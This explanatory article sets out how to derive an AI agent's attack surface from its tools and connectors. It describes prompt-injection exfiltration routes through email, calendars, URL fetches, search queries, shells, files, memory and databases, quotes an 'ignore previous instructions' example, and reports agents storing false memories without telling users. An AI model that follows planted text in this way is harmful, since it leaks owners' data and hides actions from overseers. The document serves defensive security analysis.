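# Deriving an AI agent's attack surface from its inventory of tools and connectors

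## Agents, tools and the idea of an attack surface

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and ordinary software carries it out. The model only reads and produces text. It acts through tools, which are functions such as "read file" or "send email" that the surrounding program runs at the model's request. An agent's inventory is the full list of tools it has in a session, with the accounts and permissions those tools use. A system's attack surface is all the ways an attacker can put something into it, get something out of it, or make it act. An agent interacts with the world almost entirely through its tools, so an owner should be able to learn a good deal about its attack surface from the inventory before anything goes wrong, though exactly how much is harder to say.

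### How an agent uses tools

An agent runs in a loop. A program sends the model the user's request and a list of the available tools. The model produces either an answer for the user or a request to call one tool with certain arguments. If it produces a tool request, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model, which produces another request or stops. The loop doesn't fix in advance which tools will run or in what order.

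The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard that agents use to discover and call tools offered by separate programs, called MCP servers. Its specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes the process. The agent's program requests a list of tools from a server, which returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. The page gives the example of a tool named `get_weather`, described as "Get current weather information for a location", which takes a city name or zip code as its one argument. The model selects the tool, the program sends the call with "New York" as the location, and the server returns a few lines with the temperature and conditions, which become part of the same text as everything else the model has read.

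The tool description matters because the model chooses tools largely by reading it, and the server's publisher wrote it. Servers can also label a tool, for example as read-only, but the Model Context Protocol requires the agent's program to distrust such labels unless it trusts the server. The protocol also describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without waiting for the user, but it recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call.

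A connector is a package of tools that links an agent to one outside service, often through MCP. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* gives the example of a calendar, where the MCP server holds the login and offers the chatbot tools such as "retrieve events" and "create event". Setup takes two steps that users easily confuse. The user first connects the service, which according to Privacy International gives the connector full access to it, and then permits the chatbot to use particular tools. Someone who permits only "retrieve events" may still have given the connector a login that allows much more.

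How much a tool lets an agent do depends on its scope, the limit on what a granted login or token may do. Scopes are part of OAuth, the standard that services use to let an app act on a user's account. *Scope*, from an introductory guide to OAuth, describes them as a way to give an app access to only part of an account. The guide's chapter *Defining Scopes* gives examples. Dropbox lets an app confine itself to a single folder, and Google separates access to YouTube from access to Gmail. Two agents whose tools have the same names can therefore have very different powers, so an inventory has to record scopes as well as tools.

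### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads, which the model then follows as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no direct access to the system and only writes something that it later processes. The attack also works by email. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that anyone can write to an assistant that reads a mailbox and tell it to forward the password reset emails.

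The name "prompt injection" alludes to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. David C argues that language models allow no equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

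Developers wrap each stretch of text in role tags that identify it as the user's, the model's own, or the output of a tool, and they train models to give tool output no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured whether the tags have that effect inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. They then ran the classifiers on a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning. They still scored 85% when the original tags were removed and the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags, because the style of the text affected the score more than the tags did.

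Ye and colleagues gave agents a shell and a local file of secrets, then asked them to summarise a web page. The page hid a fake user command to upload the file. That command alone succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on every model except one, where it succeeded in 26%. When the page also contained forged reasoning in the style of the target model, the success rate rose to 56–70%. All the models tested came from OpenAI, the newest being GPT-5, and the rates may well differ for later models.

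Could better training close the gap entirely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove that it cannot, for models that process trusted and untrusted text in one shared representation. Their security requirement is modest. The untrusted text may influence a decision such as whether to call a tool through what it means, but not through how someone has encoded it, so that a request in plain English and the same request in base64 should lead to the same decision. The argument begins with the problem of telling, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the smallest achievable error is

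P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text produce the same distribution of representations to 1 when the distributions do not overlap at all. Any overlap leaves some error. Untrusted text also enters the very computation that selects the tool, and finite training cannot cover the unlimited number of ways to encode one message. No mechanism inside the model can then guarantee the requirement.

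This result has two limits. First, Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that overlap occurs in the deeper layers, where the decision takes shape. Overlap is certain at the input layer, because the word "write" has the same vector whoever wrote it, and the classifier results of Ye and colleagues suggest that the assumption about deeper layers holds in real models. Second, the theorem rules out only perfect prevention. A model could still resist nearly every attack, and the theorem does not apply where something outside the model decides which tool calls go through.

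That exemption is why the inventory matters. David C advises designers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" (a privileged helper that a stranger can talk into misusing its privileges) and to assume that an injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the tools. This seems right as an upper bound, though probably a loose one, because an attacker who has planted one paragraph cannot see what the tools return unless some tool sends it out.

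The relevant attacker can write text the agent will read but has no access to its machine. They can send an invitation or publish a web page, but they cannot log in or watch the screen, and whatever they gain must pass through the agent's own tools. Not all researchers assume this attacker. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) classifies 21 permission systems from the literature. Two guard against hostile outside data alone, ten against a well-meaning but fallible agent (a category that includes outside data), and six against hostile third-party tools. The publisher of a hostile tool is a stronger opponent because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, a malicious server can describe a benign tool and implement a harmful one.

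### The attack surface in ordinary software

*Attack Surface Definitions*, a literature review by Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, credits Michael Howard of Microsoft with the metaphor of an "attack surface" and observes that security professionals have since understood it in different ways. Howard measured it with a weighted count, the Relative Attack Surface Quotient. He listed 17 features of Windows that offer likely opportunities for attack, gave each a weight and added them up. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, extended the list to 20 in 2003. An open socket (a point at which a program listens for network traffic) counts 1.0. A background service counts 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. Windows NT 4.0 with its web server scored 598.3 before the team applied a standard security checklist and 395.4 afterward.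 Machines secured this way had also escaped the Code Red worm.

Howard and colleagues admit that the sum measures each category independently, so a socket opened by an administrator-level service counts the same as one opened by a harmless service. They advise readers to compare versions of one system category by category and to give the total little weight.

In *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata and Wing (2011) replaced the expert's list with a definition. They define the attack surface as the triple ⟨M, C, I⟩, where M is the set of entry and exit points, C the set of channels, and I the set of untrusted data items. An entry point is a function that receives data from outside, and an exit point is one that sends data out. Channels are the means of connection, such as sockets. Untrusted data items are persistent data, such as files, that both the system and an attacker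 can read or write. Entry points can be indirect. If a login function passes a username to an authentication module, the module is also an entry point.

From this they derive a theorem about additions. If system A has everything in B's attack surface and something more, and the two are otherwise alike, then

attacks(A) ⊃ attacks(B).

The theorem holds because every run of B that counts as a potential attack is also a possible run of A, and A has at least one further run that uses the added item. A "potential attack" here is any run in which the system takes in or sends out data, including ordinary use. The theorem therefore shows that an addition creates more potential attacks, but not that any of the new ones would matter to the owner. Manadhata and Wing caution that a large attack surface does not imply many vulnerabilities.

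### When a model chooses the next function

Much of this carries over to agents. A calendar reader is an entry point, an email sender is an exit point, and a memory store holds untrusted data items. Indirect entry points are harder to identify. In ordinary software, a username reaches the authentication module because a programmer wrote the call, and an analyst can find that call in the code. In an agent, no one writes a call from the calendar reader to the shell. The model connects them at runtime, possibly because of text in a calendar event's description.

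Wei and Xiong (2026) argue in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that agents break an assumption behind sixty years of work on access control, that trusted code fixes the set of requests a program can make. They say an agent "writes its own program". The old principle of granting a program only the permissions it needs requires knowing those needs in advance, but an agent's needs depend on a plan it has not yet made. *How Agents Ask for Permission* even drops the usual distinction between data flow and control flow, on the grounds that instructions are just more data to an agent.

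The safe assumption is that output the model reads from any tool can influence its calls to any tool whose arguments it fills in. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists only two preconditions for attacks on tools that run code, access files or fetch pages: the tool is present, and the model controls its parameters. The attacker does not need a bug in a tool either. The threat model in *AgentGuardian* (2026) has an adversary misuse working tools, for instance in a personal assistant that is allowed to read local files and send email.

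Adding up tools one at a time, as Howard added up sockets, will therefore mislead. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that an agent's surface grows with the product of the additions, not their sum. Counting pairs of tools illustrates this. A tool is an untrusted source if it brings in text an attacker could have written, and a sink if data can leave through it or if it changes something outside the conversation. Three sources and two sinks make six pairs, and a fourth source adds two more. Each pair is a route to examine, though some will lead nowhere. The MCP maintainers take a similar view in a blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They argue that a tool that searches email is neither safe nor dangerous in itself, and that the risk arises in the session, where users combine tools from several servers. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the best-known rule for judging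 such combinations.

### An example assistant

Take a personal assistant that starts with two tools and gains three more.

| Tool | What a call does | Access behind it | Held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar reader | Returns a day's events, with titles and descriptions | The owner's calendar, read-only | From the start |
| File reader | Returns the text of a named file | The owner's documents folder, read-only | From the start |
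| Web fetch | Returns the text of the page at a given address | Any public address, no login | Added later |
| Memory | Saves notes and returns them in later sessions | A store of its own | Added later |
| Shell | Runs a command on the owner's laptop | The owner's user account | Added later |

With the first two tools, a stranger can already put text in front of the model by sending an invitation. If the model follows instructions in that text, the assistant may open the owner's documents, but neither tool can send the contents to the stranger. The chat window might provide a way, since Willison notes that a link for the user to click is enough to pass data out, yet the window does not appear in any list of tools. A forbidden outcome is a result the owner wants to rule out, such as a leak of private files or the execution of an attacker's code. Each later tool should be assessed by which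 forbidden outcomes it newly allows.

The word "allows" needs care, because whether a compromise is possible, how likely it is and whether it has happened are separate questions. A compromise is possible if the inventory contains a path from text the attacker can write to the forbidden outcome, assuming the model follows any instructions in that text. The agent's owner can work this out from the tools and their scopes. Likelihood depends above all on the model and the attacker's wording. In the web-page experiment by Ye and colleagues, changing the planted text raised the attack's success rate from almost nothing to more than half, even though the agent's tools stayed the same. Likelihood also depends on whether anyone is trying, and Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for such attacks.

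Many of the recorded attacks on agents are demonstrations. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Model Context Protocol cites researchers who combined a malicious calendar event with a calendar server and a code-execution tool. The example assistant will have nearly the same combination once it has a shell. Willison lists more than a dozen such exploits against commercial products between 2023 and 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data left rather than by making the model harder to fool.

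The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Chinese cloud company had been sending AI agents prompts to obtain local data and the agents' operating instructions, as part of its measures against abuse, and that it says it will stop. This is evidence that planted text is used outside the laboratory, but a leak would also have required an agent to comply and to have both a tool that could read the data and a way to send it back.

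## What each kind of tool adds

Deriving an attack surface starts with labelling the tools one at a time. Three questions suffice for a first pass:

1. Can an attacker write any part of what the tool returns? A yes makes the tool an untrusted source.
2. Does the tool reach private data, meaning anything the attacker could not get without the agent?
3. Can the tool send data out, or change something outside the conversation? A yes makes it a sink.

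The answers are independent, and some tools get a yes to all three questions. One attacker-written sentence in a long result is enough for a yes to the first question, because the model reads the whole result. The third question covers two kinds of harm, which an owner may want to record separately. A tool that sends data can leak it, while a tool that deletes files or places orders can do damage without touching anything secret. The answers should cover everything the tool permits, not just what its publisher built it for. Tool names often mislead about this, and publishers' descriptions and safety labels can also be wrong.

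No list of tool kinds covers every inventory. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) sorts the tools of a sample of MCP servers by function. Web access accounts for 14.8% of them, databases for 7.1%, files for 6.1% and terminals for 5.0%. The largest group, at 44.4%, is tools that each operate a specific platform, and an owner has to ask the three questions about each of those tools individually.

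### Email and calendars

A mailbox connector lets an agent read messages from anyone who knows the address, access private correspondence, and send email. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested an email attack on a Microsoft 365 connector. In three of ten attempts, the agent read the planted email, listed past emails and sent them on, using only that connector's tools.

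Removing the "send" tool helps less than it seems to if the agent can still edit mailbox settings, because it could add a rule that forwards every later message to an outside address. This risk is easy to miss because managing rules looks like housekeeping.

A calendar also holds private data, and a stranger's invitation can appear in it before the owner has responded. The tool that creates events can send data to outsiders, although it seems to change only the owner's calendar. Inviting an outside guest normally sends that guest the event's title and description. An attacker could therefore send an invitation that instructs the agent to copy the week's appointments into a new event and add the attacker as a guest.

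None of this requires the owner to be present. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an office assistant for email and calendars that monitors the inbox and starts work when a message arrives. An attacker can also control when such an agent starts work by choosing when to send the message.

### Web fetch, search and browsers

Web fetch is the clearest case of a misleading name. It returns the text of a page and changes nothing on it, so a publisher could fairly call it read-only. The answer to the first question is yes, because anyone can publish a page. The answer to the third is also yes, because the request itself carries data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the mechanism. The website receives the full address that the agent requests and commonly logs it. An attacker can tell the model to fetch an address on the attacker's site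 with a private value, such as the user's email address, added to the end. The attacker then reads the value in the log. Loading an image has the same effect, and the user may not notice.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger told both OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 about a version of this weakness that needed no click, as he recalls in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Microsoft responded that May by generally stopping Bing Chat from loading images.

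OpenAI thinks a list of approved websites would help but wouldn't fully close the channel, because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and a link that begins on an approved domain can end on the attacker's. Its own safeguard checks the exact address. A separate crawler, with no access to any user's conversations, records addresses it finds on the public web. The agent may load a recorded address automatically, but for any other address it must try a different site or ask the user. OpenAI reasons that an address that was already public is unlikely to contain this user's secret.

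This check restricts the sink, though perhaps not completely. In principle, an attacker could publish a page for each letter, wait for the crawler to record them, and have the agent open them in an order that spells the secret. The check also doesn't keep out planted instructions, since a public page can still contain them.

Data can leave through the chat window even though it isn't part of any tool, because the user may click a link that carries private data. PromptArmor, a security firm, points out that no click is needed in Telegram and Slack. These apps fetch a preview of any link in a message, so the request goes out as soon as the agent replies. An owner who runs an agent through such an app should add the app to the inventory as a sink.

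#### Search queries

Like web fetch, search sends data out as well as bringing it in, but the recipient is different, since the words of a query go to whichever service answers it. In Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, Rehberger tested this on ChatGPT's deep research mode, which works through a question for ten minutes or more without a human in the loop. At the time, OpenAI accepted a custom connector for this mode only if it offered exactly two tools, named "search" and "fetch", which kept out tools that directly edit or delete data.

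Rehberger built a connector that met the rule and logged everything it received. He enabled it alongside a connector for Linear, a service that tracks software tasks as tickets, and asked ChatGPT for a table of open issues. He planted instructions in a Linear ticket in some trials and in his connector's tool description in others. Although both connectors only retrieved information, ChatGPT sent sensitive data from the tickets to his connector as search text. One query combined details of a production service with credentials from separate tickets.

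OpenAI has since described a check in deep research that examines searches and page visits for information from the conversation that would be sent to a third party. If the check finds any, the system either shows the user the information and requires confirmation before sending it, or blocks the request.

An agent can leak private data through its web searches even without a planted instruction. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,001 research tasks that alternate between a company's private documents and the public web. A second model saw only the agent's web queries and tried to infer facts contained in the private documents. In one task, an agent first searched for a retailer's online traffic growth in 2020. It then found the figure, 15%, in a private file and included it in its next web search. No single query revealed much, but an observer could combine them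 to conclude that the retailer's traffic had grown by 15%.

The observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks when the agent was a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Training the agent only to succeed at the research raised the rate to 51.8%, while training that also penalised leaks lowered it to 6.5%. With a prompt asking for discretion, the rate was 25.5%. Everyday rates are probably lower, because Gurung and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke leaks and let the observer see every query in order.

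How much this matters depends on the recipient. An owner may accept a leak to a search company but not to a thief. However, the recipients are hard to identify. Rehberger found that ChatGPT's web search used both Bing and Shopify. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* finds that 189 of the 487 connectors in the directory for Anthropic's assistant Claude appear to pass requests on to a second AI service. For Zoom, a search of one's own meetings can reach any of ten outside AI providers, according to The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026).

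#### Browsers with the user's logins

A plain web fetch has no login, so it can't reach anything private, but a browser that the agent shares with its user can reach every account the user is signed in to. The agent can also use the browser to click buttons and fill in forms, which makes it a sink in both senses. For example, a comment on a shop's page might tell the agent to open the user's webmail, copy the newest security code and paste it into a form.

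According to The Next Web, the security firm Manifold Security found that any other extension in the same browser could fake a click on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and make it read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. A hostile extension is a stronger attacker than a stranger who can only write text, but both can reach the same accounts. An inventory that lists "browser" as one tool should therefore also list the signed-in accounts.

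### Shell

Zhao and colleagues show how a single shell tool, `execute-command`, can carry out every step of a leak. `curl` fetches a web page with planted instructions, `cat` prints a local file that holds passwords for other services, and `curl` then uploads the file to the attacker. The shell therefore gets a yes for all three abilities and can replace the web fetch tool, the file reader and often the email sender.

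A shell also lets the assistant get around the limits on its other tools. The example assistant's file reader could open only the documents folder and could not write. With a shell under the owner's account, the assistant can read or overwrite any file the owner can. It can also run programs on the laptop, and some of these may hold their own logins for services that aren't in the list of connectors, such as a code repository or a cloud service.

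Zhao and colleagues sketch an abuse path that begins with a message planted in a shared chat channel. The agent reads the channel's history, follows the planted text and runs a command that opens a reverse shell, a connection that gives the attacker a live command line on the victim's machine. The attacker, who before could only plant text and rely on the agent to follow it, can now see results, choose the next step and run commands without the model.

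Restrictions can remove most of this. A shell without network access, confined to one project folder, can't upload anything and can read only what the owner has put there. The restriction needs to be tested, because it may not hold. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, 2026) describes a code runner that blocked ordinary internet connections but still looked up domain names, so data could leave inside the names. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

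### Files and shared documents

For a file reader, the answer to the second question is usually yes, and the answer to the first depends on where the files came from. A folder of letters the owner wrote contains no text from strangers, but a downloads folder or a copy of someone else's code does. In a shared document store, anyone with permission to edit a document can plant text in it, and on some services strangers can share new documents with the owner without being asked.

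Writing to a shared store can also send data out. If an outsider can open a document the agent creates, the outsider can read whatever the agent put there, even though "create document" sounds like a change inside the owner's workspace. Zhao and colleagues used such tools to get data out in two of their test attacks. One attack, which ended by adding text to a page in Notion, a service for shared notes, leaked data in seven of ten attempts. The other, which ended by creating a document in Feishu, a Chinese office suite, did so in six.

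A tool that writes files to a local disk can also let an attacker run code. Many systems run the commands in a file called `.bashrc` each time the user opens a terminal. Zhao and colleagues describe an attack in which planted text makes the agent add one line to that file, and the line downloads and runs the attacker's program. The agent has no shell, but the program runs every time the user opens a new terminal.

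### Memory

Memory similarly lets an injection persist inside the agent. Only the agent writes to its memory store, but what it saves may come from text an attacker wrote. Memory therefore counts as an untrusted source whenever the agent saves anything derived from outside text. It also holds private data. It can't send anything out by itself, but it changes how the agent behaves in later sessions.

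An agent may save text to memory without the model deciding to. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, the assistant saves each interaction after processing it. Depending on its design, it stores a summary, extracted facts or the exact text. Other agents have no separate memory tool. OpenClaw, a personal agent, keeps its memory in ordinary text files such as `MEMORY.md`, so any tool that can edit those files is a memory tool in practice.

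Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, measured how well a stranger can exploit this with a single email. The attacker gets one attempt and cannot query the victim's agent or see how it reacts. The attack counts as a success only if the agent stores the false memory, does not reveal in its reply to the user that it did so, and behaves differently in a later session because of that memory.

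The researchers trained a model to write such emails by testing drafts on an imitation agent. They then sent emails to real agent software through a working mail server, in 56 cases not used in training. When the agent checked its inbox in the background, the attack met all three conditions in 87.5% of cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6. When the user had asked for the inbox check, the figures were 75.0% and 48.2%. A plain request to silently save the text never worked on either model.

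Zhang and colleagues also tried a countermeasure, having the user end each request by asking the agent what it checked and did. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the rate of complete success fell to 1.8%. The agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, but it now usually revealed the attack. An attentive user could then have removed the memory, though many people will not ask every time.

Suppose the stored note says that a supplier has changed its bank account, and weeks later the owner asks the agent to pay an invoice. That session may not involve email at all, and a list of its tools would show the memory store as the only route for a stranger's text. The inventory of any session with memory should therefore include the untrusted sources of every earlier session that wrote to the same store.

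Companies already attempt a mild version of this. Microsoft (2026) observed companies publishing links that open an assistant with a pre-filled prompt containing instructions meant to influence which sources the assistant remembers and recommends. Their success varied between assistants and over time.

### A survey of 12,230 tools

Zhao and colleagues looked at how common three classes of tool are among 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers. They collected the servers from two public directories and an open-source list. An external ingestion tool fetches text from sources an attacker might control, a privacy access tool reads sensitive local or personal data, and a network access tool can send arbitrary text to an outside endpoint. The first two classes match the first two questions above. The third covers only half of the third question, since it excludes tools that delete files but send nothing.

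The classification had two stages. First, a language model read the name, description and argument schema of each tool, and those of the other tools on its server, and proposed labels. Three human reviewers checked the proposals and settled disagreements by majority vote, which left 5,666 tools marked as possibly risky. Second, the researchers ran the tools in Cursor, a programming environment with a built-in agent, using harmless marker data where they could, and checked the logs for evidence that each tool behaved as labelled. Three reviewers checked these results too.

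The second stage confirmed 1,062 tools (8.7% of the total) across 370 servers (27.2%). Of these, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data, and 190 could send data out.

The confirmed figure is best read as a minimum. About 30% of the servers required accounts or tokens that were hard to obtain, and others depended on software that would not run reliably, so a tool could fail the live test without being harmless. The overlaps between classes also look too small. Only 19 tools received more than one label, and two received all three. A tool that reads email returns both strangers' text and private messages, so it should have two labels wherever it occurs. Labelling takes judgement even with three reviewers, and some individual labels are puzzling. The researchers count nine network access tools and no ingestion tools on a server for the discussion site Hacker News, although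 elsewhere they cite the same server for its many ingestion tools.

The researchers then built ten complete attacks from popular tools, nine of them by randomly combining tools from different servers. With Cursor set to run tools without asking the user, nine of the ten attacks leaked data at least once in ten attempts. The other attack had one tool of each class (a web scraper, a work-planning board and a tool that creates folders in a record collection), but the model never carried private data to the end of this unusual sequence.

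Changing the model mattered more. With the same tools (web fetch, file reader and Gmail), GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted every attempt, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in every client program tested. All four models date from 2025.

### One database connector, several sets of answers

The survey gave each tool one set of labels, but the right labels for a database tool usually depend on whose login it uses and who fills the tables. Supabase, a company that hosts databases, offers an MCP server with a tool named `execute_sql`, which runs any query the model writes. Supabase warns in its documentation that a customer could submit a support ticket containing instructions to select everything from a sensitive table and insert it as a reply to the ticket. If a developer asks an agent to show the ticket and the agent follows the instructions, the customer can read the data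 in the reply. The attack needs no web access, because the same tool brings in the instructions, reads the sensitive data and delivers it to the customer.

The agent's login determined how much data the customer could get. Pomerium, an access-control vendor, compares three roles in a demonstration of this attack. The customer's role could only create its own tickets and messages. The human support agent's role could read and answer tickets but not open sensitive tables. The developer's agent used a key that bypasses all these restrictions. If it had used the support role, it could not have opened any sensitive table, even when following the same planted text.

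Settings change the answers in different ways:

- In read-only mode, `execute_sql` cannot insert the reply, so this tool is no longer the exit. It still reads the planted text and the secrets, and any other sink can carry them away. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) calls prompt injection the main concern even in this mode, while noting that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.
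- A login limited to one table reaches only that table. If it is a public price list, the second answer becomes no. If it holds support tickets, the first two answers both stay yes.
- A limit to one project shuts out the others. Without it, as Supabase notes, the server can access every project in the account.
- If only employees can write rows, the first answer is close to no. It changes to yes on the day someone connects a public form to the database, although nothing about the tool has changed.

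The first answer can also depend on a setting in the connector. GitHub (2025) added a "lockdown mode" to the MCP server for its code-hosting service. On public repositories, anyone can open an issue, and an agent that triages issues will read it. With lockdown on, the tool that reads an issue returns an error if the issue's author has no right to change the code, and other tools omit text by such authors. GitHub presents the mode as protection against strangers hijacking automated workflows. It stops a stranger's text from reaching the agent directly, but a trusted colleague could still paste that text in.

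An inventory should record who can write the data each tool reaches, as well as accounts and scopes. The table below assumes common, fairly broad settings, and many of its "yes" entries can change to "no" with a narrower account.

| Kind of tool | Can an attacker write what it returns? | Does it reach private data? | Can it send data out or change something? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Yes, anyone with the address | Yes | Both |
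| Calendar | Yes, through invitations | Yes | Both, if it can create events with guests |
| Web fetch | Yes | No, without a login | Sends data in the address it requests |
| Search | Yes, through the results | Only if it searches private sources | Sends its query to the service that answers |
| Browser with the user's logins | Yes | Yes, every signed-in account | Both |
| Shell, unrestricted | Yes | Yes, everything the user account can read | Both |
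| Shell, no network, one folder | Only if the folder holds outside text | Only what the folder holds | Changes files in the folder |
| Local files | Only if some came from outside | Yes | Changes files if it can write, and may lead to running code |
| Shared documents | Yes, anyone who can edit or share one | Yes | Both, if it can write where outsiders can read |
| Memory | Yes, if the agent saves notes on outside text | Yes | Changes later sessions |
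| Database | Yes, if outsiders can add rows | Depends on the login and tables | Changes rows if it can write, and sends data if outsiders can read them |

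## Two rules that judge a combination of tools

The simplest way to combine the labels is to pool them. If any tool brings in strangers' text, the agent reads strangers' text, and the same applies to private data and sinks. An owner can then judge the pooled labels by either of two rules of thumb, without knowing anything about the model.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison published the lethal trifecta in June 2025 as a warning about one forbidden outcome, the theft of private data. The danger arises when an agent combines exposure to untrusted content (U), access to private data (P) and a way to communicate externally (E). With ∧ for "and", theft by planted text requires

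U ∧ P ∧ E.

Without U, the attacker cannot instruct the agent. Without P, the agent may follow the attacker's instructions but has nothing worth stealing. Without E, the agent may collect secrets, but the attacker never receives them. An agent with only P and E can still leak by accident, as the research agents in *MosaicLeaks* did through their search queries, but no attacker directs the leak.

Removing any one of the three takes something away from the user. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary Email-Bot that reads and answers its owner's mail. Suppose a spam message contains instructions for the bot to gather the inbox's contents and forward them to the attacker.

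- If the bot reads only mail from trusted senders, the spam never reaches it, but neither does an enquiry from a new customer.
- If the bot runs in a test environment with no sensitive data, it has nothing to leak, but it can't help with the real inbox.
- If the bot can write only to trusted recipients, or must show each draft to a person first, the owner keeps most of the benefit and loses some convenience.

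Restricting what the bot sends is usually the least disruptive fix, which may be why vendors tend to choose it, but blocking every way out is difficult. In a July post, Willison (2026) describes a flaw in the web fetch tool of Anthropic's Claude. The tool could open an address only if the user had typed it, Claude's search tool had returned it, or it appeared on a page Claude had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter and told Claude to find the user's profile by following the links letter by letter. Paul learned the user's name, home city and employer from the requests, because Claude remembered them from past chats. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. The attack needed no added connector, because ordinary Claude chat already had all three properties.

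### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta published its own rule in October 2025 and credits the trifecta as an inspiration. Until researchers find a way to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, Meta advises, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- **[A]** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **[B]** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **[C]** It can change state or communicate externally.

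An agent that needs all three in one session should not act autonomously. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions, or the developer must have another reliable way to check them.

Reliable detection seems unlikely soon. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, discusses a test in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the defences' developers had mostly reported attack success rates close to zero.

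Property [A] is the same as U, but the other two are wider than their counterparts in the trifecta. Property [B] adds sensitive systems (S), such as production settings, to private data. Property [C] adds changing state (W), such as deleting a file or placing an order, to external communication. With ∨ for "or", the rule requires supervision if

U ∧ (P ∨ S) ∧ (E ∨ W).

Any inventory that meets the trifecta also meets this condition, but the Rule of Two flags other inventories too. For example, a support agent might read customers' tickets and be able to cancel orders in a shop's database, but have no way to send anything out. It doesn't meet the trifecta because it can't leak data, but the Rule of Two still flags it because one planted ticket could make it cancel every order.

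The two rules can also disagree about the example assistant. With only the calendar reader and the file reader, it has untrusted input and private data, and both rules pass it as long as data cannot leave through the chat window. Adding web fetch gives it external communication, so both rules flag it. If the owner adds memory instead, the trifecta still passes the assistant, but the Rule of Two's verdict depends on whether saving a note counts as changing state. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher's annotated copy of Meta's post, raises the same question about an agent's internal state. A sensible answer is yes if the state outlasts the session, as a saved note does.

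#### What "within a session" means

For Meta, a new session starts with a fresh context window, which contains none of the earlier text. The properties therefore depend on what the agent has already read as well as on the tools it has now. If the agent reads a stranger's web page and the owner then disconnects the browser, the page is still in the context and can still influence the next call. A secret the agent has read also stays in the context.

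*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) turns this into a stricter procedure. A session keeps its properties even after the agent loses the access that introduced them, and sub-agents inherit them. A session begins only when an owner starts a task, so the agent can't clear these properties by requesting a new session. Notes in a memory store can still bypass this procedure.

Meta allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to anything sensitive, then switch permanently to internal systems with its communication disabled. By Meta's own definition of [C], the switch should also remove write access, because the web text remains in the context and could lead the agent to damage the internal systems.

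#### All eight combinations

The table assumes that an attacker can only plant text. A system counts as sensitive if its misuse would seriously harm the owner.

| [A] Untrusted input | [B] Sensitive access | [C] Change or send | Worst outcome | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The agent gives a wrong answer | Allowed |
| Yes | No | No | Planted text misleads the user | Allowed |
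| No | Yes | No | The agent gives a wrong answer about private matters | Allowed |
| No | No | Yes | The agent makes a mess in a system of little importance, or bothers outsiders | Allowed |
| Yes | Yes | No | Planted text uses private details to talk the user into a harmful step | Allowed |
| Yes | No | Yes | An attacker uses the agent against other people, for instance to send spam | Allowed |
| No | Yes | Yes | The agent deletes or discloses something important by mistake | Allowed |
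| Yes | Yes | Yes | An attacker steals private data or damages a sensitive system | Needs supervision |

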